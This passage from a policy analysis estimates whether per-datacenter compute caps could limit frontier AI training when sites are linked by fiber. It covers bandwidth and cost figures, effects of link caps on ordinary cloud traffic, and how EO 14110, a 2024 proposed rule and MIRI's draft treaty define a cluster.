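Some of the work of building a frontier model hardly needs fast links. A site that only generates text, like the Atlanta site in the earlier example, doesn't have to exchange gradients. In reinforcement learning, such a site receives the current parameters from time to time, produces attempts at tasks and sends them back with their scores. A trainer elsewhere then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

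Suppose a site with 50,000 H100-equivalents generates attempts for a model that has 2 trillion parameters and uses 100 billion of them for each token. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10^11 operations. If the chips reach 10% of their nominal speed, which is a rough guess for text generation, each one produces 500 tokens per second.

- **Text going back.** The site produces 25 million tokens per second. Sending 8 bytes for each, to identify the token and record how likely the model thought it was, takes 1.6 Gbps.
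- **Parameters coming in.** At 16 bits each, the parameters are 32 terabits. Sending a fresh copy every ten minutes takes 53 Gbps.

The total is about 55 Gbps. Training the same model synchronously across sites, with 4.8-second steps, would need 6.7 Tbps, about 120 times as much. On a 10 Gbps link, a new copy of the parameters would take 53 minutes to arrive, and the site would generate text with a model up to an hour or two out of date. The developer could reduce this delay by compressing the parameters or sending only the changes.

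Synthetic data needs even less bandwidth, because the generating site runs a finished model and needs to receive its parameters only once. The site in the example would produce about 2 trillion tokens per day, almost twice the text used to train Covenant-72B. Sending them at 4 bytes per token would take 0.8 Gbps, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary business traffic.

However, training on the generated text still needs fast links. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it, but chips run closer to their full speed during training. An H100 running at 30% of its nominal speed takes about 2 milliseconds to train on a token, the same time it takes to generate one at 10%. If the trainer used every token once, one training site could therefore use the output of only about one generating site of equal size. More generating sites would be useful only if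 the trainer discarded most of the attempts, or if several sites shared the training.

How much this would weaken a cap depends on reinforcement learning's share of computing, which developers rarely publish. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing as pretraining. No frontier developer appears to have published a comparable breakdown in 2026. If reinforcement learning took half of a run's computing and generation took half of that, a developer could move about a quarter of the run to poorly connected sites without using DiLoCo.

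## Does a per-site cap work if the links are not capped?

A per-site cap alone does little to stop a large training run if the developer owns several permitted sites and can lay fiber between them, because the sites can train the model together while each obeys the cap. How much the cap slows the developer then depends on the price of the links and the difficulty of running several sites instead of one.

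### Ten linked sites

Suppose a cap allows 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, and a developer wants to do a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the size of Grok 4's. At 30% of nominal speed, one full site performs 3 × 10^19 operations per second, so alone it needs

5 × 10^26 / (3 × 10^19) = 1.7 × 10^7 seconds, or about 195 days.

Ten linked sites need about 19 days. A single campus with a million H100-equivalents, which the cap forbids, would take the same time.

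The links have to carry the gradients. Assume the model has 10 trillion parameters, five times as many as Llama 4 Behemoth, and that each step takes 3 seconds of computing. At 16 bits per parameter the gradient is 160 terabits. If the sites may spend 5% of each step exchanging it, or 150 milliseconds, each link needs

160 terabits / 0.15 seconds = 1.1 Pbps

in each direction, which takes about 21 fiber pairs. With neighboring sites 210 km apart, the average in Epoch AI's 23-site example, the ring would be 2,100 km long, and the signal would use up about 10 of the 150 milliseconds. Each link in a ring of ten carries only nine tenths of the gradient, which roughly makes up for this.

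The 3-second step is about as long as the developer could reasonably make it. If the model used one in 18 of its parameters for each token, as Epoch AI's model does, the run would cover about 150 trillion tokens, and each step would process 270 million of them. That is close to the critical batch size of about 300 million tokens, found by scaling down Epoch AI's figure with the square root of the dataset size.

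### What the links cost

Epoch AI publishes the prices behind its 23-site network. Burying fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer, each fiber pair adds $57 per kilometer, and a switch that handles 51.2 Tbps costs about $21,600. The table uses these prices for the ten sites.

| | Ten sites, 1.1 Pbps links | Epoch AI's 23 sites, 6 Pbps links |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber, including digging | $115 million | $290 million |
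| Switches | $9 million | $120 million |
| Transceivers, at an assumed $10,000 each | $270 million | $3.5 billion |
| Datacenter construction | $11 billion | $90 billion |
| Servers | $19 billion | $150 billion |
| Links as a share of sites and servers | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The costs for the ten sites also use Epoch AI's prices of $9 million per megawatt for construction and $3 million per 72-chip rack for servers. Rahman lists such a rack at 162 × 10^15 operations per second, so a million H100-equivalents need about 6,200 racks and 1.2 gigawatts.

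Epoch AI estimates that its network would cost $410 million, but that leaves out transceivers, the devices that send and receive each wavelength. The 23 sites would need about 345,000 of them. At $10,000 each, they would cost eight times as much as the rest of the network, so the estimate is probably several times too low. It also leaves out amplifiers, which Epoch AI expects to add only $2.4 million to $4.8 million. That looks low for 120 fiber pairs, but even 100 times as much would only about double the $410 million. With these corrections, the links would still cost far less than the sites.

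Actual spending gives a rougher check. In 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quoted Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its datacenters. That is about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate. The deals presumably cover much more than one training network, but they suggest that real networks cost more than unit prices alone would imply.

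Digging accounts for nearly all the cost of installing fiber. For the ten sites, the 21 fiber pairs make up about 2% of that cost, so a developer who digs has little reason to lay only as much fiber as one training run needs. Where dark fiber (fiber already in the ground but not yet in use) connects the sites, the developer doesn't have to dig. WhiteFiber's 83 km link uses dark fiber, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement from WEKA, a storage company that worked on the link. The ten-site ring would need about eight times that link's capacity between each pair of neighbors.

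### What a cap still does on its own

A developer with ten sites has more to build, staff and maintain than a developer with one campus. Epoch AI names most of these disadvantages but doesn't estimate their size.

Ten sites may fall under ten sets of local rules, and fiber that crosses state lines needs its own permits, which Epoch AI expects to be complex. But smaller sites are easier to power. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process, and that utilities prefer smaller customers in different regions because those customers are easier to replace. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 120 megawatts, below that threshold. For new sites, a cap at this level could therefore shorten the wait for power but add delays for fiber, and it is hard to tell which effect would be larger.

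The largest effect of a per-site cap without a cap on links would probably be a temporary delay while the owners of existing campuses spread their chips over more sites. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI datacenter had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the record has doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater and Meta's Hyperion will each have about 5 million when complete. Under a cap of 100,000, the owner of either campus would need about 50 sites, and most of its chips would sit idle until those sites were built. A cap that exempted existing sites would not cause this delay.

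**Staff.** Each site needs its own technicians, and Epoch AI notes that skilled workers may be scarce in some places. But ten sites are not many for a large company. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters above 10 megawatts worldwide and says this is probably an undercount. The extra staff matter more if the developer wants to keep the project secret, because every technician could report it.

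Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on about 16,000 chips, according to Rahman. At that rate, a million chips would have about 20 failures an hour, whether they were in one place or ten. The links between sites can also fail, but a ring of ten sites keeps working when one link is cut. If each of the ten links were down 1% of the time, independently, two or more would be down together about 0.4% of the time. The software for restarting and coordinating the run would be more complicated, but the developer has to write it only once.

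Outsiders could easily see ten 120-megawatt sites and 2,100 km of digging, as they could a single 1.2-gigawatt campus. If the site cap is the only rule, an inspector who sees all ten sites has nothing to object to. Seeing them helps only if the agreement also forbids something the sites might do together, such as a training run above a certain size.

Epoch AI points out that any training method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, while the reverse isn't true. Developers who spread training across sites therefore risk missing an advance that needs fast connections between all the chips. The risk is small as long as each site is large. At the 14 bytes per parameter used earlier, training the 10-trillion-parameter model takes about 140 terabytes of memory per replica, or the memory of about 1,750 H100s. A site with 100,000 H100s could hold more than 50 replicas and keep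 all the exchanges that need the fastest connections within the site.

Slower links also call for larger batches, which slow training by an amount that is easier to measure. By Bergsma and colleagues' formula, a single campus of a million H100-equivalents could use batches a fifth as large and finish in 12 days instead of 19. The ten sites could match this by exchanging gradients five times as often, but that would take links of 7 to 8 Pbps and roughly $2 billion of equipment, or about 7% of the cost of the sites and servers. If the formula holds at this size, the cap either delays the developer by a week or adds $2 billion to its costs.

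Apart from the time needed to break up existing campuses, these effects are small for a company that can afford a $30 billion cluster.

### Where researchers disagree

Epoch AI considers spreading a training run across sites feasible and cheap, but expects companies to prefer single campuses. That preference is weak evidence of what developers would do under a cap that rules such campuses out. Writing about power shortages, Epoch AI argued that utilities unwilling to supply multi-gigawatt sites were unlikely to hold back AI. The same reasoning applies to a cap, because a regulator who refuses to permit such sites would put developers in much the same position.

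The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about decentralized training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough datacenter capacity to train frontier models, even counting capacity spread across several locations, and governments could track their chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing. A developer who made each site small enough to hide would still need fiber, and its construction would be easy to track.

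Newer evidence on ownership mostly supports them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that further tracing would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. The ten sites in the example hold about that many in total, though nothing suggests that one owner has all the untraced chips.

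But Heim and Pilz were discussing whether governments can keep track of who trains large models, not whether a site cap limits the training. A government could know about all ten sites, their owner and their fiber, and still have no legal means to stop the run. So their argument supports regulating companies or training runs more than capping sites.

Their view may not last. In the same article, Epoch AI's Ege Erdil said the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training, but that researchers understood reinforcement learning less well. Reinforcement learning needs less communication, so it could remove the need for the large sites and fiber projects that make monitoring easy.

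Other researchers think site caps fail without supporting rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that a developer could split a run into many smaller tasks that each obey the limit on a cluster but together exceed the limit on training. Inspectors would struggle to notice this unless they could add up the computing done in separate clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar argument about governments that cheat on a treaty. It judges that a state could easily afford to split a run over 20 datacenters, even if this cost 30% more than a centralized run. The 30% is illustrative, and the ten-site example suggests a premium of about 1% to 7% when the developer can lay its own fiber openly.

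*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, extends the worry to laws with compute thresholds. Spreading a run over many sites could hide a breach of such a threshold, but the run would still be illegal, whereas a per-site cap allows a run that is split this way.

The most skeptical view comes from a researcher named Mueller. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes him calling AI computing "just distributed computing". He argues that governing it would take total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. He may be right about small models, which many people could train on ordinary equipment. His argument is less convincing for the ten-site run, because few companies can secretly buy the specialized chips it needs, equivalent to a million H100s, or its links of 21 fiber pairs.

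Most proposals already include something besides a site cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that five restrict bandwidth or latency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests treating a cluster as large if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if the chips are in many locations. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that MIRI's draft treaty also adds up the chips at different sites if they are networked to work together. Under either definition, the ten linked sites would count as one cluster of a million H100-equivalents and break the cap. Inspectors would then have to find out which sites work together, which is much harder than measuring each one.

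### How the height of the cap changes the answer

The next table applies different caps to the same run, with the total held at a million H100-equivalents. Each site needs switches and transceivers to exchange the full gradient with its two neighbors at 1.1 Pbps. This link equipment costs about $28 million per site regardless of how many chips the site holds, so its share of the budget grows as sites shrink.

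| Cap per site (H100-equivalents) | Sites needed | Time for one site alone | Link equipment compared with the cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 19 days | None needed |
| 100,000 | 10 | 195 days | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.3 years | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 years | 95% |
| 16 | 62,500 | 3,300 years | About 60 times |

A cap of a million doesn't affect this run, while a cap of 100,000 makes it slightly more expensive and somewhat slower to set up.

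With a cap of 10,000 chips per site, the developer has to run 100 sites, and links take up a noticeable share of each site's budget. The run is still possible because each site has room for several replicas of the model, and its chips can together send 4 Pbps, at 400 Gbps each, which is enough to fill both of its links. Dealing with 100 local authorities and laying fiber to 100 places would be a bigger obstacle than the equipment.

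With a cap of 1,000 H100s per site, synchronous training on this pattern no longer works. The site's chips can send only 0.4 Pbps, well below what even one link needs, and one replica of the model no longer fits in the site's memory. The developer would have to split each replica over several sites, train a smaller model or use low-communication methods. A cap this low therefore restricts communication without any rule about links, although chips with more memory or faster connections would weaken the effect. Partly for this reason, *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible response to distributed training.

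A low cap combined with limits on the links would slow training much more. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes limiting each group of 72 chips to a 1 Gbps outside connection, and estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chips. The company has not yet built the system, and it used an AI model to produce the analysis behind the estimate.

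Lower caps also make cheating easier to hide. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a site's cooling units look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole site fits in a 12-meter shipping container. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one study, and that an owner who tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed.

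One proposal limits processing speed to 10^19 operations per second (10,000 H100-equivalents), and another limits it to 10^20 (100,000 H100-equivalents). Both also ban training runs above 10^27 operations. If the speed limits apply to each site separately, one site would need about 11 years to reach the banned size under the lower limit and 13 months under the higher one. Ten linked sites would need 13 months under the lower limit and 39 days under the higher one.

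The lowest cap in the table, 16 H100-equivalents, would rule out fiber networks like these, but it would not stop every large run. In Rahman's simulations, the hardware for a run of more than 10^26 operations over ordinary internet connections costs $3.8 billion.

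## What else do links between datacenters carry?

Links between datacenters carry much more than gradients, so capping them to close the gap left by per-site caps could also affect other traffic. Companies use the same fiber for copies of stored data, backups, video, search indexes, users' requests and the parameters of finished AI models. Some of this traffic can wait until the middle of the night, while some causes trouble if it arrives a few milliseconds late.

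At today's traffic levels, a cap of 100 Tbps per site would affect few ordinary services. A cap of 10 Gbps would cripple a general cloud region, a group of datacenters from which a company sells computing and storage to many customers. A site that holds only AI chips could do most of its ordinary work even at 10 Gbps.

### Copies, backups and failover

Storage is the largest use. *Effingo* (Nawrot and Morton, 2023), an article on Google's internal copying service, gives three reasons to copy files between sites. Distant copies survive a disaster that destroys one site, data stored near users loads faster, and a site with spare disks can take what another has no room for. *Network Entitlement* (Ahuja, Dangui and colleagues, 2022) found that fewer than ten services generated most of the traffic in each priority class on Meta's backbone, the private network that joins its datacenters. Most of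 those services store data.

The bandwidth a copy needs is its size divided by the time allowed. Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) every day takes

10^15 bytes × 8 bits / 86,400 seconds = 93 Gbps.

Google's copying service moves an average of 1.2 exabytes a day, 1,200 times as much, according to Slashdot's *Need To Move 1.2 Exabytes Across the World Every Day* (2024). That is equivalent to a steady 111 Tbps. ESnet, the network that links the US national laboratories, carried 1.77 exabytes in all of 2024, about as much as Google's service moves in a day and a half.

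Most copying can wait for hours. *DDCCast* (Noormohammadpour and Raghavendra, 2017) schedules copies as late as their deadlines permit, which leaves room for urgent traffic. *On Efficient Data Transfers Across Geographically Dispersed Datacenters* (2019) suggests storing data at datacenters along the route during busy hours and sending it on later. Under a link cap, methods like these would lower peak traffic without reducing the total.

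Some database traffic between sites is sensitive to delay. A bank may confirm a payment only after a second site has stored the record, so every write takes at least one round trip, about 1 millisecond for sites 100 km apart and 10 milliseconds for 1,000 km. Companies therefore keep such copies at nearby sites. The volume is modest, with 100,000 writes per second of 10 kilobytes each coming to 8 Gbps. But if backups fill the link, the writes queue behind them and every payment takes longer to confirm.

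Operators avoid this by ranking their traffic by priority. At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, message queues, which pass records between programs, and one of its caches of frequently used data make up 49% of the high-priority traffic between datacenters (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Net-P4ct*). The distributed file system makes up 52% of the low-priority traffic.

Failover, in which other sites take over the work of one that has failed, needs capacity that mostly sits idle. In an example from Chen and colleagues, ByteDance has 400 Gbps between two regions and reserves 240 for guaranteed traffic and emergencies. Amazon needed its spare routes in 2024, when a landslide damaged four undersea cables off Ivory Coast while other cables in the Red Sea were out of service. According to AWS's *Building resilience*, the company rerouted traffic along the west side of Africa, and customers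 in Cape Town stayed connected. A cap on installed capacity would force operators to give up some of this reserve. A cap on data sent would not, but it would restrict traffic during emergencies unless the rules made an exception.

### Video, search and users' requests

Video takes up much of the internet's capacity but little of the capacity between datacenters. If a million people near one city watch the same program at 5 Mbps, they receive 5 Tbps in total. A cache in that city can serve them all from one copy, which it fetches once at 5 Mbps. At ByteDance, content delivery accounts for 6.5% of the low-priority traffic between datacenters.

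The saving disappears if a company bypasses its caches. Ahuja and colleagues describe a Meta service that began fetching content from distant datacenters instead of caches near users. Traffic from one region rose 10% above the predicted peak, and other services lost data. Converge Digest reports that Meta uses better caching to limit the growth of AI traffic on its backbone.

Search engines copy their indexes to many sites to answer queries close to users. Google's copying service moves web and media indexes and ranking signals, among other data, according to Google's Gary Illyes, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo* (2024). An index that arrives an hour late still works, although results about breaking news would be out of date.

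User requests need a quick response but can use very little bandwidth. Sending 50 tokens per second to each of a million chatbot users, at 4 bytes per token, would take 1.6 Gbps. Using a datacenter 4,000 km away adds 40 milliseconds of round-trip delay, which few users would notice. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) lists the use of expensive AI chips at distant locations as one reason that serving AI models requires a high-bandwidth global network.

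### AI models in use

A developer also has to send each new model to the sites that will run it. For a 10-terabyte model, roughly 5 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, delivery in ten minutes takes

10^13 bytes × 8 bits / 600 seconds = 133 Gbps

per receiving site. Nobody needs a new model that fast on most days. A 10 Gbps link would deliver it in 2.2 hours, and sites could pass the data on to one another as it arrives, so that the developer's own site would have to send it only once.

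Splitting the work of answering a request between sites takes far more bandwidth. A model first processes the whole prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer one token at a time, which depends more on fast memory. Different chips suit the two phases, but the second phase needs the KV cache, a large set of intermediate results from the first. Operators have therefore kept both phases in one datacenter.

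*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calculates the bandwidth needed to run the two phases of inference in separate datacenters. With prompts averaging 32,000 tokens, 512 H200 chips running the first phase would send 3.8 Tbps for one conventional model and 2.1 Tbps for another. Some newer models store a fixed-size summary in most layers instead of results for every token. One of these, Ring-2.5-1T, needs about 170 Gbps. For a datacenter of 10,000 chips running such a model, the paper estimates about 1.8 Tbps. That figure matches prompts of 128,000 tokens, and the same calculation for 32,000-token prompts gives 3.2 Tbps.

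Even 1.8 Tbps is more than the 1.35 Tbps that would be enough to train Llama 3.1-405B synchronously with full overlap, so a cap tight enough to slow that training run would also restrict a large site that splits its inference (running a finished model to answer requests) with another site. The loss would be moderate, because the operator could go back to running both phases of inference at one site. In the paper's test on one of Moonshot's models, the split system handled about 15% more requests for the same money.

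| Use | Example of bandwidth | Delay it tolerates | Likely response to a tight cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups and stored copies | 93 Gbps for a petabyte a day | Hours | Reschedule, keep fewer copies |
| Synchronous database copies | 8 Gbps for 100,000 writes per second | A few milliseconds | Exempt |
| Failover | Up to all the traffic of the failed site | Seconds | Exempt in emergencies |
| Video and other content | 5 Mbps per program and cache | Seconds if live, otherwise hours | Add caches |
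| Search indexes | Part of Google's 111 Tbps | Minutes to hours | Reschedule |
| New AI models | 133 Gbps for 10 terabytes in ten minutes | Hours | Reschedule |
| Text requests and answers | 1.6 Gbps per million users | About a tenth of a second | Exempt |
| Inference split between sites | 1.8 Tbps for 10,000 chips with a newer model, 41–74 Tbps with a conventional one | About a second | Move both phases to one site |

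The exemptions would be small compared with the storage traffic, but low-communication training needs even less bandwidth. In principle, a developer could train a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B across sites at 3.4 Gbps, less than half of the database traffic in the table. A developer could therefore hide a training run in any exempt category of that size.

### How large the private networks are

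Koley and Singh report that traffic on Google's wide-area network (WAN), which connects its datacenters and cloud regions around the world, grew tenfold from 2020 to 2025. Google Cloud's *Modern network for AI-era applications and workloads* reports a sevenfold increase in bandwidth over the same years. Both figures could be right if Google now uses a larger share of its links' capacity. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Meta's backbone traffic had grown from the order of 10 Tbps to the order of 100 Tbps in five years, and Chen and colleagues report similar growth in the capacity of ByteDance's network.

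Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability* puts the company's WAN capacity at more than 4 Pbps in late 2025. Converge Digest's *HOTI25* gave a figure of 2 Pbps earlier that year. Microsoft also claims 18 Pbps of "overall capacity", triple the mid-2024 level, but doesn't explain what that figure includes.

Amazon publishes its network's length but not its capacity. According to theCUBE Research, the network has 9 million km of fiber, 50% more than a year earlier. Length is a poor guide to capacity, and Amazon and Microsoft probably count it differently, since Microsoft lists only 500,000 miles (800,000 km).

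None of these companies appears to publish the share of its traffic that comes from AI. The best evidence is from ByteDance, where machine learning makes up 21% of low-priority traffic, but Chen and colleagues don't report how much of its traffic is low-priority. Amazon says only that AI is adding significantly more traffic.

Companies are now building much larger links for AI training. AppLogic Networks (2024), a company that sells traffic-analysis software, estimates that the whole internet carries 33 exabytes a day, or about 3 Pbps on average. Meta plans 16 to 48 Pbps between one pair of regions, which is 5 to 16 times that average. Gage, writing for the network-equipment maker Ciena, reports that AI customers want tens of Pbps between sites, far more than conventional datacenter links provide.

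The fiber market shows the same growth, although the figures come from a seller. Zayo told customers that demand for its long-haul dark fiber doubled in 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*. Demand within metropolitan areas rose by up to 20 times in some markets with heavy AI construction. These figures cover purchases by Zayo's own customers and don't separate training from inference or cloud storage. Zayo also has reason to emphasize demand because it is building 8,000 miles of new and expanded routes. Large cloud companies and telecom carriers bought 95% of its long-haul fiber, so a cap on long links would mostly affect a small number of buyers.

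### What caps of 10 Gbps, 1 Tbps and 100 Tbps would do

Google's copying traffic gives a rough idea of what a cloud region needs. If all 111 Tbps moved between its 43 cloud regions, each would send and receive about 2.6 Tbps on average. Some copies probably stay within a region, which makes this estimate too high, but it is also too low in other ways, because the figure is from 2024 and leaves out peaks and traffic that doesn't use the copying service. Microsoft's 4 Pbps of capacity, divided among its roughly 60 regions, comes to about 67 Tbps each. The table below treats a whole region as one site, but a cap on each building would also restrict traffic inside the region.

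| Cap per site | General cloud region | Site with only AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | Room for 0.4% of Google's average copying; backups and indexes fall hopelessly behind | Text answers still fit; new models take hours to arrive; split inference nearly stops |
| 1 Tbps | Room for 38% of the average copying; companies keep fewer copies and process data where it is stored | Split inference limited to about 5,500 chips with a newer model |
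| 100 Tbps | Little effect on average traffic; less spare capacity at the largest regions | Affects conventional split inference above roughly 13,000 to 24,000 chips |

Even the highest cap would eventually become a problem for cloud regions. Google's tenfold growth over five years is about 58% a year. At that rate, 2.6 Tbps would reach 100 Tbps in eight years.

Operators would partly determine which services lose out first. Without rationing, every service on a full link suffers. Ahuja and colleagues describe a faulty version of a video app that downloaded several copies of the same video. Within three minutes, traffic was 50% above the prediction, and Meta's network lost up to 8% of the data in one priority class. Meta now gives each large service a quota for each region, usually for three months at a time. ByteDance reviews its quotas every month and charges teams that request much more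 than they use. A company with such a system could meet a modest cap by cutting low-priority traffic, mostly storage copies, with little effect on its customers.

A site with only AI chips would lose less from a limit on its links. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would train on 2,000 trillion tokens, or 8 petabytes of text at 4 bytes per token. Delivering all of it over 100 days would take a total of 7.4 Gbps across 23 sites. Text answers would also fit within a 10 Gbps link, but 2,000 video streams of 5 megabits per second would fill it. Large collections of training video would have to be sent well in advance, because each petabyte would take more than nine days.

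Backing up a training run at another site would also become slow. A saved copy of the model in the earlier ten-site example is about 140 terabytes. Sending it would take 19 minutes at 1 Tbps and 31 hours at 10 Gbps. The developer could keep frequent copies on site and send one to another site every few days, but it would risk losing a few days of work in a fire.

A strict cap would disrupt other services much less if it applied only to AI sites, but companies differ in how far they separate those sites from the rest of their networks. Microsoft built a dedicated network for its Fairwater sites, though it also connects them to the rest of its cloud. *GGN* (Alimi, Balkanay and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google instead merged its two wide-area networks into one, partly because of demand from AI. Gemini shares Google's global network with YouTube, Search and Maps, so a cap on all of a site's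 traffic would affect them too. Microsoft advertises more than 60 "AI regions", about as many as it has cloud regions, so a regulator who used that label would also cap ordinary cloud services.

Choosing the level of the cap is harder. A cap of 100 Tbps would have little effect on ordinary services, but it would constrain only training runs far larger than Llama 3.1-405B's. To make that run take twice as long, the cap would have to be about 1 Tbps, which would already burden cloud regions.

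## What could a cap on the links look like?

A regulator who wants to cap links has to decide which connections to count before choosing a number. The simplest design limits the data rate on the fiber leaving each site. A regulator could instead count linked sites as one, so that together they must stay under the per-site cap. It could also limit the total number of chips a developer or country owns, regardless of where they are or how they are linked. A pod limit would divide each site into small groups of chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else.

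### A limit on each site's outside links

A cap has to cover all the traffic leaving a site, because if it applied to each link, the developer could add more links. In the ten-site example, each site sends nearly a full gradient to each of its two neighbors, or about 290 terabits per step.

The effect of a cap also depends on the period over which traffic is averaged. The ten sites send their gradients in a burst of 150 milliseconds and then compute for 3 seconds, so each site's traffic peaks at about 2 Pbps but averages about 90 Tbps. A cap of 100 Tbps averaged over a minute would not slow this run, but the same cap applied at every moment could make it take twice as long if the developer didn't overlap sending with computing.

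In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a similar limit as a security measure. It would cap how much data can leave a datacenter, so that stealing a model's parameters would take too long to be practical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares this with a limit on training. If sending one set of gradients takes ten hours, few developers would train across the link, but a thief would still wait ten hours for a finished model. A limit meant to prevent theft therefore has to be much stricter.

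### Counting linked sites as one

Two US government texts show how much depends on the definition of a cluster. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. It required companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power, but did not cap them.

The official text in the Federal Register (2023) has three conditions, which applied until the Secretary of Commerce set others. The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that a chain of connections is enough, so if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to the cluster. Together, the machines needed a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, the speed of 100,000 H100s.

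Two linked sites of 60,000 H100-equivalents would have escaped this definition because neither reached the threshold alone. The same wording appears in a provision on foreign customers of US cloud companies. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations, but only if the customer trained them on a cluster that met the definition. A customer who trained a model of that size across those two sites would not have been covered. (The order's general duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations had no such condition.)

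In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). It raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the words about a single datacenter, so the two sites could have counted as one cluster. But the proposed rule still referred to "data center networking", and a company could argue that 100 km of fiber between two campuses doesn't count as that. The department's request for comments on the thresholds mentioned only "networking". Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified whether the speed applied to one machine's connection or to the whole link.

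MIRI's draft treaty has a much broader definition. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between their machines is more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together", at any speed.

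MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the connections between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacenter, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

In April 2026 MIRI added a memory threshold to its definition of a covered cluster, which now also includes any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The old definition allowed unregistered clusters of slow chips with a lot of memory, which can hold larger models. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the developer to use five times as many clusters.

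| Text | Network condition | Size condition | When separate sites count as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 100 Gbit/s, inside one datacenter | 10^20 operations per second | Never |
| Proposed reporting rule (2024) | Over 300 Gbit/s | More than 10^20 operations per second | If the link is "data center networking" |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Over 25 Gbit/s, or joint work at any speed | More than 16 H100-equivalents | If either network condition holds |
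| MIRI's revision (2026) | Same | Same, or more than 1,280 GB of memory | Same |

Of these conditions, only the one about joint work covers low-communication training over a slow link. But inspectors can apply it only if they know what the chips are doing, and an owner caught with one small cluster can deny that it was part of anything larger.

The speed conditions are easier to check, but they would also restrict ordinary cloud networks if a regulator combined them with a site cap. Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a cloud company has five AI sites of 50,000 joined by its ordinary network. Those links carry far more than 25, 100 or 300 Gbit/s, since the average Google cloud region moves about 2.6 Tbit/s of copied files alone. The five sites would count as one cluster of 250,000 and break the cap, even if the company never trained a model across them. This is not a problem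 in MIRI's treaty, which monitors every large site anyway. To cap linked sites without breaking up cloud networks, a regulator would need a threshold in the terabits per second or would have to rely on the condition about joint work.

### A limit on a developer's or country's total

If a developer could own only 53,000 H100-equivalents in total, a run the size of Grok 4's would take a year with the chips running at 30% of their nominal speed, wherever they were located. Inspectors would not need to measure any fiber. But the developer would also have to serve all its customers with those chips, so a cap low enough to prevent large training runs would also shut down most commercial AI.

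MIRI's treaty draft, by Scher and colleagues, limits the training instead. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Participating governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and watch how owners use them.

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a way to check such a limit. The owner keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify the entries, for example by rerunning some of the work in a datacenter that both sides trust. The owner then shows that the chip hours not accounted for are too few for a forbidden run.

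This kind of accounting works much better for a high limit than a low one. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 930,000 hours on one H100 at 30% of its nominal speed. A developer with a million H100-equivalents has 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for 99.99% of them to rule out a hidden run of that size. For a limit of 5 × 10^26 operations, accounting for 95% would be enough. Scher and Thiergart also call a datacenter that both sides trust "a tall order".

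One recommendation is to track chips rather than datacenters, partly because distributed training will let many datacenters work as one. A limit on totals fits this advice, but it requires a way to distinguish chips that are serving customers from chips that could be training.

### Limits around each pod

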